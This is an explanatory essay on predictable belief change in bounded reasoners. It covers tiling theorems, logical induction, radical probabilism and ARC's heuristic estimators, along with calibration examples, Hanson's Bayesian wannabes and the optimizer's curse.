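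- **Knowledge of its procedure.** The agent is certain that it will choose by its usual rule, though it needn't know which action the rule will select.
- **Faith in its own maximising.** Supposing only that it will carry out its part of the best joint plan, whatever that is, the agent expects to do at least as well as it would under the best plan it can name.

Under these assumptions, the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Fairness implies that forcing a choice is worth no more than the best joint plan that includes it. The last assumption implies that the agent expects to do at least as well by relying on itself to maximise later. Coordination and knowledge of its procedure then imply that it already does this, so it gains nothing by forcing the choice.

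Demski and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's faith in its own maximising is a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A bounded player often can't know this. She may see that a position offers a strong attack but doubt she will find the right moves in her remaining ten minutes. The assumption excludes such doubts, so the theorem takes for granted much of the self-trust that a bounded agent would have to justify. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a self-published attempt to weaken the assumption, allows for a shortfall whose average shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

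Demski and his co-authors suggest logical induction as a starting point for agents with limited computation, but they give only conjectures about how to get a tiling theorem from it. One obstacle is that an updateless agent judges its actions by its starting credences, and a logical inductor's early credences can be almost anything. The agent would therefore be committed to policies it chose before doing any serious thinking.

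### Changing belief without learning a proposition

A logical inductor can change its credences after thinking for longer without becoming certain of any proposition that would explain the change, unlike a reasoner that updates only by conditioning. In a June 2020 talk, Demski presented this as a lesson from logical induction about rational belief in general, and connected it with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism.

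Jeffrey's best-known example is a person who sees a piece of cloth by candlelight. She becomes more confident that it is green, but can't state anything she learned with certainty that justifies exactly this change. Jeffrey held that the change may still be rational. Similarly, someone who thinks about a conjecture for an hour may feel that the considerations now favour it more strongly, without being able to list everything that persuaded her.

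Any such change can be described as if evidence had caused it, as long as no credence rises from zero. When the person goes from 60% to 80%, the odds on her claim rise from 3:2 to 4:1, so the hour of thought had the same effect as evidence 8/3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Demski, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, calls this virtual evidence and finds it easier to work with than Jeffrey's formula.

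But this description doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A person who has taken LSQ could also say that she had received very strong virtual evidence that she can fly. Demski answers that a radical probabilist trusts her later beliefs only if they result from a way of thinking she endorses, which excludes thinking that a drug or a fault has disrupted. He concedes that this is his interpretation and doesn't follow from the axioms, but it matches what a logical inductor does, which is learn to trust the later results of its own procedure without conditioning on anything.

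Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian Logical Induction, an unpublished construction that Demski and colleagues describe, restores updating by conditioning. Each day the reasoner learns a proposition that lists all of that day's prices. The construction stipulates that today's credence in φ, conditional on tomorrow's list being Q, equals the price Q gives to φ. Today's credence must therefore equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices for φ, weighted by their probabilities. If tomorrow's price can only be 0.9 or 0.3, and today's is 0.6, each of those prices must have probability 0.5. When the new prices arrive, adopting them is the same as conditioning on the list.

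The stipulation is an exact reflection principle, so it gives the wrong answer for a sentence about that sentence's own price tomorrow. If tomorrow's price list gives "my price tomorrow is below 0.5" a price of 0.5, the sentence is certainly false, yet the reasoner must assign it 0.5 conditional on that list. This does not break the construction because a sentence containing a whole price list is too long for the day's traders to bet on.

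The reasoner can also meet the requirement that prices average out in a useless way, by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Its expected credence then equals its present one, as conservation requires, but it gave probability 0 to every price change that actually occurs. Demski and colleagues reject this solution because a logical inductor's prices do change and its ordinary credences come to reflect that. They take it as a sign that Eisenstat's conditions are incomplete, since a reasoner can satisfy them while its beliefs about whole price lists conflict with its beliefs about individual prices.

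## Estimators that should not predict their own errors

A logical inductor gives weight to a way of reasoning only after that reasoning has produced good predictions. But mathematicians often revise their estimate of a quantity as soon as they see a plausible argument that falls short of a proof, because they can see how the argument works. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* whether an algorithm could do the same.

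A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set Π of formal arguments about Y, and outputs an estimate of Y, written G(Y | Π), or G(Y | π) when there is a single argument π. The arguments need not be proofs. Like a proof verifier, the estimator uses only the arguments it is given and doesn't search for its own. But it must output a number even when Π is empty, whereas a verifier gives no verdict until it has a valid proof. Nobody has yet found a general-purpose estimator that behaves sensibly, and much of the work so far has gone into deciding what counts as sensible.

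### The presumption of independence

An estimator needs a default for quantities whose relationship nobody has examined. Christiano, Neyman and Xu would estimate the average of a product XY as the average of X times the average of Y until an argument shows that X and Y are related. They call this default the presumption of independence, and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule in 2012.

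We can estimate how many of a million consecutive numbers near 10¹² begin a pair of twin primes, x and x + 2. About one number in 27.6 is prime. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, about one number in 763 would begin a pair, giving about 1,310 pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime as an arbitrary number, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 then lowers the estimate by a quarter. A large prime x leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 avoids being a multiple of 3 only half the time, compared with two-thirds of the time for an arbitrary number.

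| Connections taken into account | Estimated number of pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 1,310 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2,620 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 1,960 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 1,840 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 1,730 |

The last figure is about 30% above the first. Nobody has proved that it is roughly right, so a new argument could still overturn it.

For pairs of the form x and x + 1, the same default again gives 1,310, and it assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. Both conclusions turn out to be wrong once somebody notices that either x or x + 1 is even. Conservation of expected evidence would not let a credence fall from 1 to 0, so these probabilities are not credences in the usual sense. Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept this. In their view, the probabilities cover only chance variation among the numbers and leave out the risk of having overlooked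 a connection.

They do want the estimates to behave like averages in some respects:

- **Linearity.** For constants a and b, G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π).
- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone who has a proof that Y ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at or above 0, whatever other arguments Π contains.

A valid argument does not have to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimator starts by estimating their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth.

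### What an estimator expects of its own estimate

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In its simplest form, the principle requires that

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

Here the outer G estimates an expression that includes the inner G(Y | π). If the left side were 3, the estimator would put Y 3 above its own estimate of Y, based on the same argument π, so it should already have added the 3 to that estimate. The person who said 60% and forecast 80% has the same conflict.

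The paper's main example is Y, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. An estimator given no arguments should estimate each digit as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and the sum as 90. Let π₁₀₁ be a calculation of the digit for √101, π₁₀₂ the same for √102, and so on.

| Digits calculated | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| 5 | 90.5 |
| 5, 4 | 90 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 86.5 |
| 5, 4, 1, 9 | 91 |
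| All twenty | 78 |

The property that Christiano and colleagues call iterated estimation relates one row to another. For every expression Y and all sets of arguments with Π′ ⊆ Π, it requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Let Π′ contain only π₁₀₁, and let Π contain both π₁₀₁ and π₁₀₂. Given only π₁₀₁, the estimator must predict that its estimate from both arguments will be 90.5. That estimate is actually 90, which the estimator could calculate by working through π₁₀₂. Christiano and colleagues don't want it to do this, because an estimator should use only the arguments it has received. When Π′ and Π are the same set, iterated estimation and linearity together give the simple equation above.

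### The ordinary law compared

The name comes from the law of iterated expectations,

E[E[Y | H] | H′] = E[Y | H′]

where H′ is some information and H is that information plus more. The law averages over outcomes. If a random draw were to decide the digit for √102, the later expectation would be 86 plus that digit. It could be anything from 86 to 95, and its average would be 90.5.

The sixth decimal digit of √102 can only be 4, so G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) is one fixed number, and only the set of arguments changes between the two sides of the equation. Another difference is that the ordinary law of iterated expectations follows from the definition of conditional expectation, so every probability distribution obeys it, whereas a proposed algorithm might fail to satisfy iterated estimation. No Expected Net Update, the similar theorem for logical inductors, holds for an existing algorithm, but only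 in the long run.

Iterated estimation also ignores how someone chose the arguments. Suppose someone supplies only π₁₀₁ and π₁₀₄ because these digits are a 5 and a 9. The estimate rises from 90 to 95, although the true sum is 78. Before receiving them, the estimator must still predict that its later estimate will be 90. A reasoner who knew how the supplier chose would expect a rise, just as the troll's victim could have expected a fall. Christiano and colleagues list such cherry-picked arguments as an unsolved problem. One proposal, to penalise an argument for each computation it contains, could help people search for good arguments but wouldn't stop bad ones from misleading the estimator.

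### Errors that another estimate reveals

Although Persi's listener could not predict any drift in her credence, she could predict that she would end up overconfident by 0.05, whichever side of the coin he named.

The paper's other property, error orthogonality, rules this out. For all expressions X and Y, and all sets of arguments with Π₁, Π₂ ⊆ Π, it requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

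The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The equation requires this error to be uncorrelated, according to the estimator, with its estimate of any quantity X. If they were correlated, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

In the listener's case, let X and Y both be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Her credence is 1 half the time, with an average error of −0.05, and 0 the other half, with an average error of 0.05. The product of her error and credence averages −0.025, so she violates the analogue of error orthogonality while satisfying the analogue of iterated estimation.

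The conditions on the three sets are needed. In the table below, Y is again the sum of the twenty digits and X is the digit for √101.

| Π, for the estimate of Y | Π₁, for the estimate of X | Π₂, for the outer estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | None | 0 |
| None | None | π₁₀₁ | (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25 |
| None | π₁₀₁ | None | 8.25 |

The result of 2.25 does not indicate a fault, because the outer estimate uses an argument that the estimate of Y did not have. The 8.25 is the variance of a digit equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and it arises because the estimate of X uses an argument that the estimate of Y ignores.

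Deriving iterated estimation from error orthogonality by setting X to 1 requires an extra assumption. G(1 | Π₁) always equals 1, but the outer G receives it as a piece of code, and linearity does not require the outer G to treat that code as the number 1 when it appears in a product.

### Passing by special treatment

An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by a trick. Whenever the expression to be estimated had the form of its own output for a larger set of arguments, the estimator would return its present estimate of Y.

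Suppose an estimator of a sum of digits counts every uncalculated digit as 9. Its estimate starts at 180, and the first four calculations take it to 176, 171, 163 and 163. The estimate can never rise, and it ends at 78. With the trick, the estimator would still predict at the start that its later estimate would be 180, as iterated estimation requires. It would forecast no drift even though its actual estimates drift far downward, as can also happen with a person's credences.

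Christiano and colleagues want iterated estimation to result from the estimator's general behaviour, and they leave open whether linearity and respect for proofs would rule out the trick. They also find the two properties awkward to use in designing an estimator, because even the simplest equation contains the code of the estimator being designed.

### Accuracy over many expressions

Their alternative, called accuracy, replaces the outer G with an average over a probability distribution D of expressions. Let f(Y) be the estimate of Y, and let X be a predictor, meaning some other number that one can calculate from the expression. The estimator f is X-accurate if, on average over D,

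(Y − f(Y)) · X = 0

With X = 1, this requires the average error to be zero, which is the counterpart of iterated estimation. With X = f(Y), it requires the product of the error and the estimate to average zero. This is self-accuracy, the counterpart of error orthogonality. If an estimator is 1-accurate both before and after it receives a further argument, its average estimate over D stays equal to the average of Y.

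For example, let Y be 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Estimator | Average error | Average of error × estimate | Average of error × c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3c₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6c₂ | 0 | −18 | 2 |
| 2c₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimator 3c₂ is 1-accurate and self-accurate but not c₁-accurate, and adding 2c₁ would make it perfect. The estimator 2c₁ passes all three tests even though it omits c₂, because c₂ is not among the predictors in the table.

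An estimator is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X cannot reduce its average squared error. This suggests combining the estimates from several arguments by linear regression, which finds their weighted sum with the smallest average squared error. The result is accurate with respect to each estimate and to itself. Christiano and colleagues tried this on two problems.

### Partial sums that overlap

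Take n random quantities that have a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and ask for the average of their product. By a theorem that Isserlis proved in 1918, one can find it by listing every way of dividing the quantities into pairs. Each way contributes the product of the covariances of its pairs, where a covariance measures how two quantities vary together. Writing Σ₁₂ for the covariance of the first and second quantities, the answer for four quantities is

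Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃

Mathematicians call this sum the hafnian. For 20 quantities it has about 655 million terms, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute it in general. A natural heuristic argument adds up only some of the terms. Even a partial sum with a huge number of terms can be quick to compute if it factors into brackets like the one above. If D draws each covariance independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, every partial sum is both 1-accurate and self-accurate.

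The difficulty is in combining two of them, because the weights depend on how many terms they share. Suppose each contains 100 terms. Regression gives each a weight of 100/(100 + the number of shared terms), so finding the weight requires counting the overlap. If they share no terms, each gets a weight of 1, so regression adds them. If they share 50, each gets a weight of 2/3. If they are identical, a weight of 1/2 each will do.

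Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the terms shared by two partial sums is #P-hard. They turn a logical formula into two such sums, whose shared terms correspond one to one with the ways of making the formula true. An efficient method for counting shared terms could therefore also efficiently count the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

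The theorem covers only weighted sums of the two estimates. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other efficient combination is accurate either, but they haven't proved it. They do prove that one can get approximately accurate results by drawing random terms from one partial sum, checking how many belong to the other, and using the estimated overlap. This method is fast unless the estimates are near duplicates, as when two very large partial sums differ by a single term. They don't know whether an efficient method exists for those cases.

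A bounded reasoner could therefore have two quick estimates, each unbiased on average, and be unable to calculate the weights that would combine them correctly. The remaining error doesn't violate the norm against predictable drift if no procedure she could carry out would have removed it.

### An accurate estimate that makes no sense

The permanent of a square matrix is also a sum of products. Each product takes one entry from every row, with no two entries in the same column. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Computing large permanents is also #P-hard, but the presumption of independence gives three quick estimates for an n × n matrix:

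- The row estimate multiplies the row totals together and then multiplies by n!/nⁿ. It treats the choices of column in different rows as independent.
- The column estimate does the same with the column totals.
- The whole-matrix estimate raises the total of all the entries to the power n and multiplies by n!/n²ⁿ. It ignores both rows and columns.

Here the regression is easy. If D draws the entries independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the weights for a 3 × 3 matrix are about 0.87 for the row and column estimates and −0.30 for the whole-matrix estimate. The results can be odd:

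| 3 × 3 matrix | Permanent | Row estimate | Column estimate | Whole-matrix estimate | Regression | Row × column ÷ whole-matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry is 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8.7 | 6 |
| One entry is 9, the rest are 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −1.8 | 0 |

A matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent, so −1.8 is impossible. Christiano and colleagues found no natural way to correct this while keeping the estimator accurate. The estimator could output a constant whenever all the entries are non-negative, but this would discard the information about the matrix from the three arguments.

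The formula in the last column is more sensible, and it is never negative for these matrices. It multiplies the whole-matrix estimate by one correction for the rule about rows and another for the rule about columns. But it is undefined when the whole-matrix estimate is 0, and the researchers know of no natural distribution over which it is accurate. *Research update*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind both papers, attributes the inaccuracy to multiplying the corrections, because accuracy depends on adding them.

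Christiano and colleagues therefore reject accuracy as a definition of unpredictable error. They consider the arbitrary choice of D perhaps that definition's greatest weakness. The regression gives 8.7 for the matrix of ones because its weights suit random entries of both signs, and nothing in the problem makes those the right matrices to average over. They still believe that a good estimator, if one exists, should satisfy some formal version of the principle, but they have no version to recommend.

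Linearity and respect for proofs are not enough. An algorithm in Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), has both properties for circuits built from logic gates, but uninformative arguments change its estimates.

### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center has since set itself a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an estimator given a suitable short explanation of a function's structure should estimate the function's average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same computing time. The principle concerns the accuracy of the estimates and sets no condition on the estimator's predictions of its own later output.

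The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term with no formal definition yet. Roughly, it must deduce its estimate from the function's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a simple structural argument puts the average output of a function of n bits at 0, but the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because no argument connects the inputs the estimator has tried with the rest.

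This rule lets the estimate drift predictably. If n is 10 and the function always outputs 1, the estimate will be about 0.10 after 100 inputs, 0.20 after 200 and 0.49 after 500, and will reach 1 after all 1,024. Anyone who learns from experience would predict the rise long before the end. The Alignment Research Center answers that a short explanation of why the function always outputs 1 should exist, and that the estimator needs to receive it. Until then, the estimate doesn't reflect a pattern that a logical inductor could learn to exploit.

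The researchers are mainly interested in neural networks, where they hope to estimate the chance of failures too rare for sampling to find. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved that their method needs less computation than sampling when the required error is small enough. The saving is a factor proportional to the network's width, and the proof covers networks of fixed depth with random weights and polynomial activation functions. In tests with a different activation function, on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, the method beat sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

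These guarantees concern average squared error over random weights, so they are again about frequencies, and they don't extend to trained networks. Wu and colleagues suggest investigating the broader conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure in other settings, including matrix permanents and logic circuits.

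## Whether a foreseen change must be adopted now

Someone who says 60% and expects to say 80% after an hour's thought can see the conflict without the help of a market or a general-purpose estimator. According to the LessWrong essay that compared her to a stock market, she should adopt the 80% at once. Written out, the argument runs:

1. I expect my credence to be 0.80 after an hour of computing.
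2. My credence will then be better informed than it is now.
3. I can use this expectation now at no great cost.
4. So I should raise my credence to 0.80 now.

The conflict between her forecast and her 60% shows only that one of them has to change, and the forecast may be the one at fault. She may remember the conjectures she came to accept after long thought and forget the ones she gave up. If so, she should drop the forecast and keep the 60%.

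The premise that her later credence will be better informed is meant to settle which one. The argument works only if that later credence is, on average, neither too high nor too low. Greater accuracy isn't enough, because Dorst's referee expected to become more accurate by checking the proof but would have lost accuracy by moving straight to the credence she expected to reach.

An average later credence of 0.80 is 0.20 too high by the standard of her present 0.60, so she can't keep her present credence, her forecast and her trust in her later self together. If she accepts the premise, she is deciding that she should give up the 0.60. She needs a reason to trust her later self that doesn't depend on the 0.60, such as a record of how similar hours of work turned out or an understanding of why this kind of work leads to the truth.

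### Thinking that does not improve a belief

Thought can improve a credence without new observations. *On the role of time in perceptual decision making* (2015) investigates the hypothesis that people use the time before a judgement to refine an estimate of their own uncertainty by sampling, rather than to take in more sensory evidence. Suppose a full calculation would justify a credence of 0.70 in a claim, and someone approximates it by imagining the situation repeatedly and taking the fraction of times the claim comes out true. Her figure will typically be off by about 0.14 after 10 samples and by about 0.05 after 100. The extra samples make her figure more accurate without changing its average, which is 0.70 in both cases.

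Rumination lacks this benefit because it goes over the same material again. Suppose a mathematician has submitted a paper and thinks there is a 10% chance that its main lemma is wrong. She then remembers that she used an unfamiliar technique, which she thinks is twice as likely if the lemma is wrong as if it is right. Her odds that the lemma is wrong should go from 1:9 to 2:9, a credence of 0.18. But she lies awake thinking about the technique, and each time she treats it as a new reason for doubt. If she counts it four times, her odds reach 16:9 and her credence 0.64.

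She may know herself well enough to foresee this, but that is a reason to go to sleep, not to doubt the lemma. Roush's *Second Guessing* cites psychological research in which people who chronically doubted their own judgement tended to be indecisive and anxious, and to change their opinions when they heard other people's. A defender of immediate correction can accept all this, because the argument only requires a reasoner to adopt the results of thinking that she has reason to trust.

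Motivated search is harder to deal with because it often mixes useful work with wishful thinking. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) suggest that people generally tend to believe what they want to believe. They mention a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

Suppose an inventor has credence 0.60 that her design will work and expects to reach 0.80 after an evening of calculations. She thinks the calculations will be informative, but that hope will make her final credence 0.15 too high on average. By Briggs's formula for discounting a later credence, she should move to 0.65. The objection therefore reduces the correction from 0.20 to 0.05. The 0.15 is harder for her to estimate, since the same hope may lead her to underestimate it. Figures for other people's designs would help, because her hopes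 can't have affected them.

Cowen and Hanson compare a person who tries to do this to a company with many irrational employees and a truth-seeking chief executive. The chief executive treats the employees' reports as data and tries to correct for their biases before making any official statement. Many of these corrections will be wrong, but the company will not knowingly publish a biased figure.

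### Believing something because one expects to believe it

A person who adopts whatever she expects to believe could end up believing anything. If she predicts that her credence in a claim will be 0.93 tomorrow, and moves to 0.93 because of that prediction, it may well still be 0.93 tomorrow. Her forecast would then be correct and her credence would not have drifted further, even though she had no reason to choose 0.93.

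How serious this is depends on where the later credence comes from. Suppose it will be the average of her starting credence and 0.80, the figure a calculation alone would give her. At 0.60, she should forecast 0.70. If she adopts 0.70, her forecast rises to 0.75, and if she keeps adopting each new forecast, she moves to 0.775 and on towards 0.80. But if her later credence would simply equal her starting credence, she would forecast 0.60 at 0.60 and 0.93 at 0.93, and every number would satisfy the rule.

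She can avoid the loop by asking what the calculation would lead her to believe if she had made no forecast. If she has no answer, her forecast gives her nothing to adopt.

### Two hundred marked proofs

A mathematics teacher glances at each proof her students hand in and writes down her credence that it is correct. Then she checks it properly. Over 200 past proofs, her quick credences averaged 60%, but 140 of the proofs (70%) were correct. When a new proof arrives, she can add ten percentage points to her quick credence in a second or two.

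If she gives every proof a credence of 0.60, her average squared error is 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22. If she gives every proof 0.70, it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The improvement of 0.01 is the square of her bias. If her quick credences vary from proof to proof, adding ten points to each gives the same improvement, as long as they are ten points too low on average and none is above 0.90.

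Hanson (1998), in *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, gives a general account of reasoners like her, whom he calls Bayesian wannabes. A Bayesian wannabe wants to hold the estimate that a perfect Bayesian would reach from the same information, but her limited computing power leaves her with an error. She can choose a calibration adjustment for her estimates, such as the teacher's ten points.

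Hanson assumes that the teacher can't tailor the adjustment to every situation, because that would require the calculations she is unable to do. She has to use the same adjustment for a whole set of situations, in her case all the proofs she has only glanced at. Hanson proves that the adjustment with the lowest average squared error over that set, like the best-scoring rules that MacFie looks for, leaves no average error.

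Dividing the proofs more finely can improve on this with little extra effort. Suppose half of the 200 proofs are in geometry, where 80% are correct, and half are in algebra, where 60% are correct. Her quick credences average 0.60 in both. Adding 20 points to her geometry credences and none to her algebra credences would reduce her average squared error by 0.02, twice as much as adding ten points to all of them.

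Her record also has to be long enough. The 70% is partly a matter of chance, and if she corrects by the bias she observed rather than her true bias, she may overshoot or undershoot. If her true bias is ten points, her average gain depends on the number of proofs on record as follows:

| Proofs on record | Average gain in squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.011 |
| 21 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.006 |
| 200 | 0.009 |
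| 1,000 | 0.010 |

With 200 proofs, she loses only about a tenth of the gain to chance, but with 10 she would do better not to adjust her first impressions.

She must also keep asking the question in the same form. If she adds ten points to "this proof is correct", she has to subtract ten points from "this proof contains an error". If she had asked half her questions each way, her record might have shown no average bias, even though she underrated her students throughout.

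In this case, every premise of the argument holds. She expects a proper check to raise her credence by ten points on average, her record shows that she can trust the checks, and the correction takes her almost no effort. If she still writes down 0.60, she is knowingly accepting a worse score. But the correction removes only 0.01 of an average squared error of 0.22, and she has to check the proofs to remove the rest.

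### Disagreeing with a later self

Hanson developed this account of error to study why people keep disagreeing. His main theorem concerns two Bayesian wannabes who start from the same prior, consider themselves nearly unbiased, and are well aware that one has a higher estimate than the other. If they also recognise a few simple relations between their estimates and their biases, they must disagree about the average error of one of them, and each thinks the other is miscalibrated.

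An agent's average error is the same in every possible state of the world, so private information about the world is irrelevant to it, and a disagreement about it must be about computation. Hanson's example is two people who estimate the volume of a coin using different values for pi, 3.14 and 22/7, each knowing which value the other uses. In the abstract of his later article, *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), he likewise concludes that disagreements do not fundamentally come from different information.

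The person who says 60% and her later self are not quite a pair of this kind, because she can't be sure exactly what she will think in an hour. Still, the theorem suggests that if she stays at 60%, regards that figure as unbiased and keeps her forecast, she has to believe that her later self will be 20 points too high on average. Someone about to take LSQ has good reason to believe something like this, but there are usually no grounds for it before an hour of careful mathematics.

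Cowen and Hanson add a reason to take the later opinion seriously even though it will contain no new information about the world. People's estimates depend on their mental context, which includes their style of analysis, the assumptions they chose and what they were recently thinking about. A truth-seeker who doesn't know which context is most reliable should prefer to average over many. An hour of thought will usually take her through several contexts, whereas the 60% estimate came from one.

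### When the only forecast is the calculation

Suppose a programmer has to say whether an unfamiliar program will print an even number. She has never worked with anything like it, and nobody has kept a record of similar guesses. After looking at the code, she gives "even" a credence of 0.60. Running the program would take an hour, and she knows of no quicker way to learn more about its output.

The reasoner can't predict where another hour of thinking will lead without doing that thinking, and by then she will have the answer instead of a forecast. Her present credence is all she has to go on, and based on it she expects no change on average. The argument for immediate correction therefore fails at its first premise.

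She might still suspect that a credence based on one look is biased, but she can't correct for the bias if she doesn't know its direction. Suppose her credences on programs of this kind are either ten points too low or ten points too high, and she considers both equally likely. If she adds ten points anyway, she is equally likely to end up unbiased or 20 points too high. Her expected squared bias rises from 0.01 to 0.02, so the groundless correction loses her exactly as much accuracy as the teacher gained from a well-founded one.

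Knowing the direction is still enough to be useful. If a credence is too low by b on average, raising it by c improves the average squared error by c(2b − c), which is positive whenever c is less than 2b. A person who is sure that her credences are too low by at least five points on average can safely add five points, even if she has no idea how much larger the bias is.

### The cost of looking for drift

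Most cases fall between the teacher's and the programmer's. A reasoner often has no record to hand but could put one together, using time she could have spent on the question itself. Horvitz and Breese (1990) study this kind of trade-off in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, where a system has to divide its effort between solving a problem and reasoning about how to solve it.

The mathematician with the ten-hour search for a proof started with a credence of 0.5, which gives an expected squared error of 0.250. By her own probabilities, one hour of searching reduces this to 0.237, a gain of 0.013. She could instead spend the hour checking her old notebooks to see how often such searches succeed. If she found a bias of ten points, correcting it would gain her 0.010. If she thinks there is an even chance that the notebooks reveal such a bias, her expected gain is 0.005, less than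 half the gain from searching.

For a single conjecture, she should search and leave her bias uncorrected. If she expects to work on another 20 similar conjectures, an hour with the notebooks could make her credences in all of them more accurate. Checking for drift is therefore often worth the time only if a reasoner will face many similar questions.

The check is also a computation, and its result can drift too. Suppose she goes through the notebooks from memory and the successful searches come to mind first. After 20 cases, she may think she has been 25 points too low, and the figure may not fall to ten points until she has gone through all 200. If she knows successes come to mind first, she could have foreseen the fall. She can prevent much of it by taking the cases in date order, but then she might wonder whether the early cases resemble the later ones, and such doubts could continue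 without any obvious end.

Roush proposes a rule for such corrections that also suggests where to stop. A witness is 95% sure that John is the murderer, then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Under Roush's rule, she should change her credence to match how reliable she believes she is. If she believes that people as sure as she was are right 70% of the time, her new credence should be 70%. The rule can also raise a credence, and it helps only if her beliefs about her reliability are sound.

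After each correction, the teacher could ask how reliable the corrected figure is. Roush answers that this is a new question that needs its own evidence. The teacher's 200 proofs are evidence about her quick credences. To judge her corrected credences, she needs proofs that she first put at 0.60 and then moved to 0.70, and she may have only 12 of those. With so few, correcting by the observed bias would improve her accuracy on average only if her remaining bias were larger than about 13 points. Each further question has a smaller set of relevant cases, so she will eventually have too little evidence to answer the next one. Roush suspects that this often happens after the first step.

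On this account, pathological self-doubters go wrong by treating every round of doubt as the same question, one they already have the evidence for. The programmer has no evidence even for a first correction, so by Roush's principle she should not make one.

### The option that looked best

Choosing between options can create a foreseeable change even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose an engineer roughly estimates how much money each of three designs would save. The errors in her estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £1 million. She will pick the design with the highest estimate and then calculate its saving exactly.

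If she had named a design beforehand, she could expect its estimate to stay the same on average. But a design is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is positive. If all three designs would save the same amount, the highest estimate is £0.85 million too high on average. With 30 equally good designs, it would be about £2 million too high.

James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper, where they used the example of three equal options, which the reference page *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, presents the effect for students. A short argument shows why the curse can't work the other way:

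1. The highest estimate is never lower than the estimate for the design that is really best.
2. That design's estimate is unbiased, so the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the real saving from the best design.
3. The chosen design can't save more than the best design does.

The average disappointment shrinks as the designs become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, here in millions of pounds:

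| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

An error in the 2006 paper's original simulation made the effect look much weaker than it was. For a gap of 1, the paper reported a disappointment of 0.22 instead of 0.54.

This violates the norm for many claims, since "take the highest of the three" takes about as little computation as a rule can. An engineer who knows about the curse should therefore lower her highest estimate before she makes the exact calculation.

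Smith and Winkler's remedy, quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, is to start with a prior distribution for the true values, update it on the estimates by Bayes's rule, and rank the options by the resulting averages. If the prior and the errors are both normal, each estimate moves towards the prior average by a simple formula:

corrected estimate = m + (estimate − m) × s²/(s² + e²)

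Here m is the average saving from designs of this kind, s is the standard deviation of their true savings, and e is the standard deviation of the error.

If such designs save £5 million on average, and s and e are both £1 million, the fraction is 1/2. Rough estimates of £7 million, £5 million and £4 million then become £6 million, £5 million and £4.5 million. Over many choices among three such designs, the highest rough estimate averages about £6.2 million, while the chosen design's true saving averages about £5.6 million. The chosen design's corrected estimate also averages about £5.6 million, so the engineer no longer expects to be disappointed.

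The correction can also change her decision. If a fourth design has an estimate of 7.4 but its error has a standard deviation of £2 million, the fraction is 1/5 and the corrected estimate is 5.48, so the design with the highest rough estimate is no longer the best choice.

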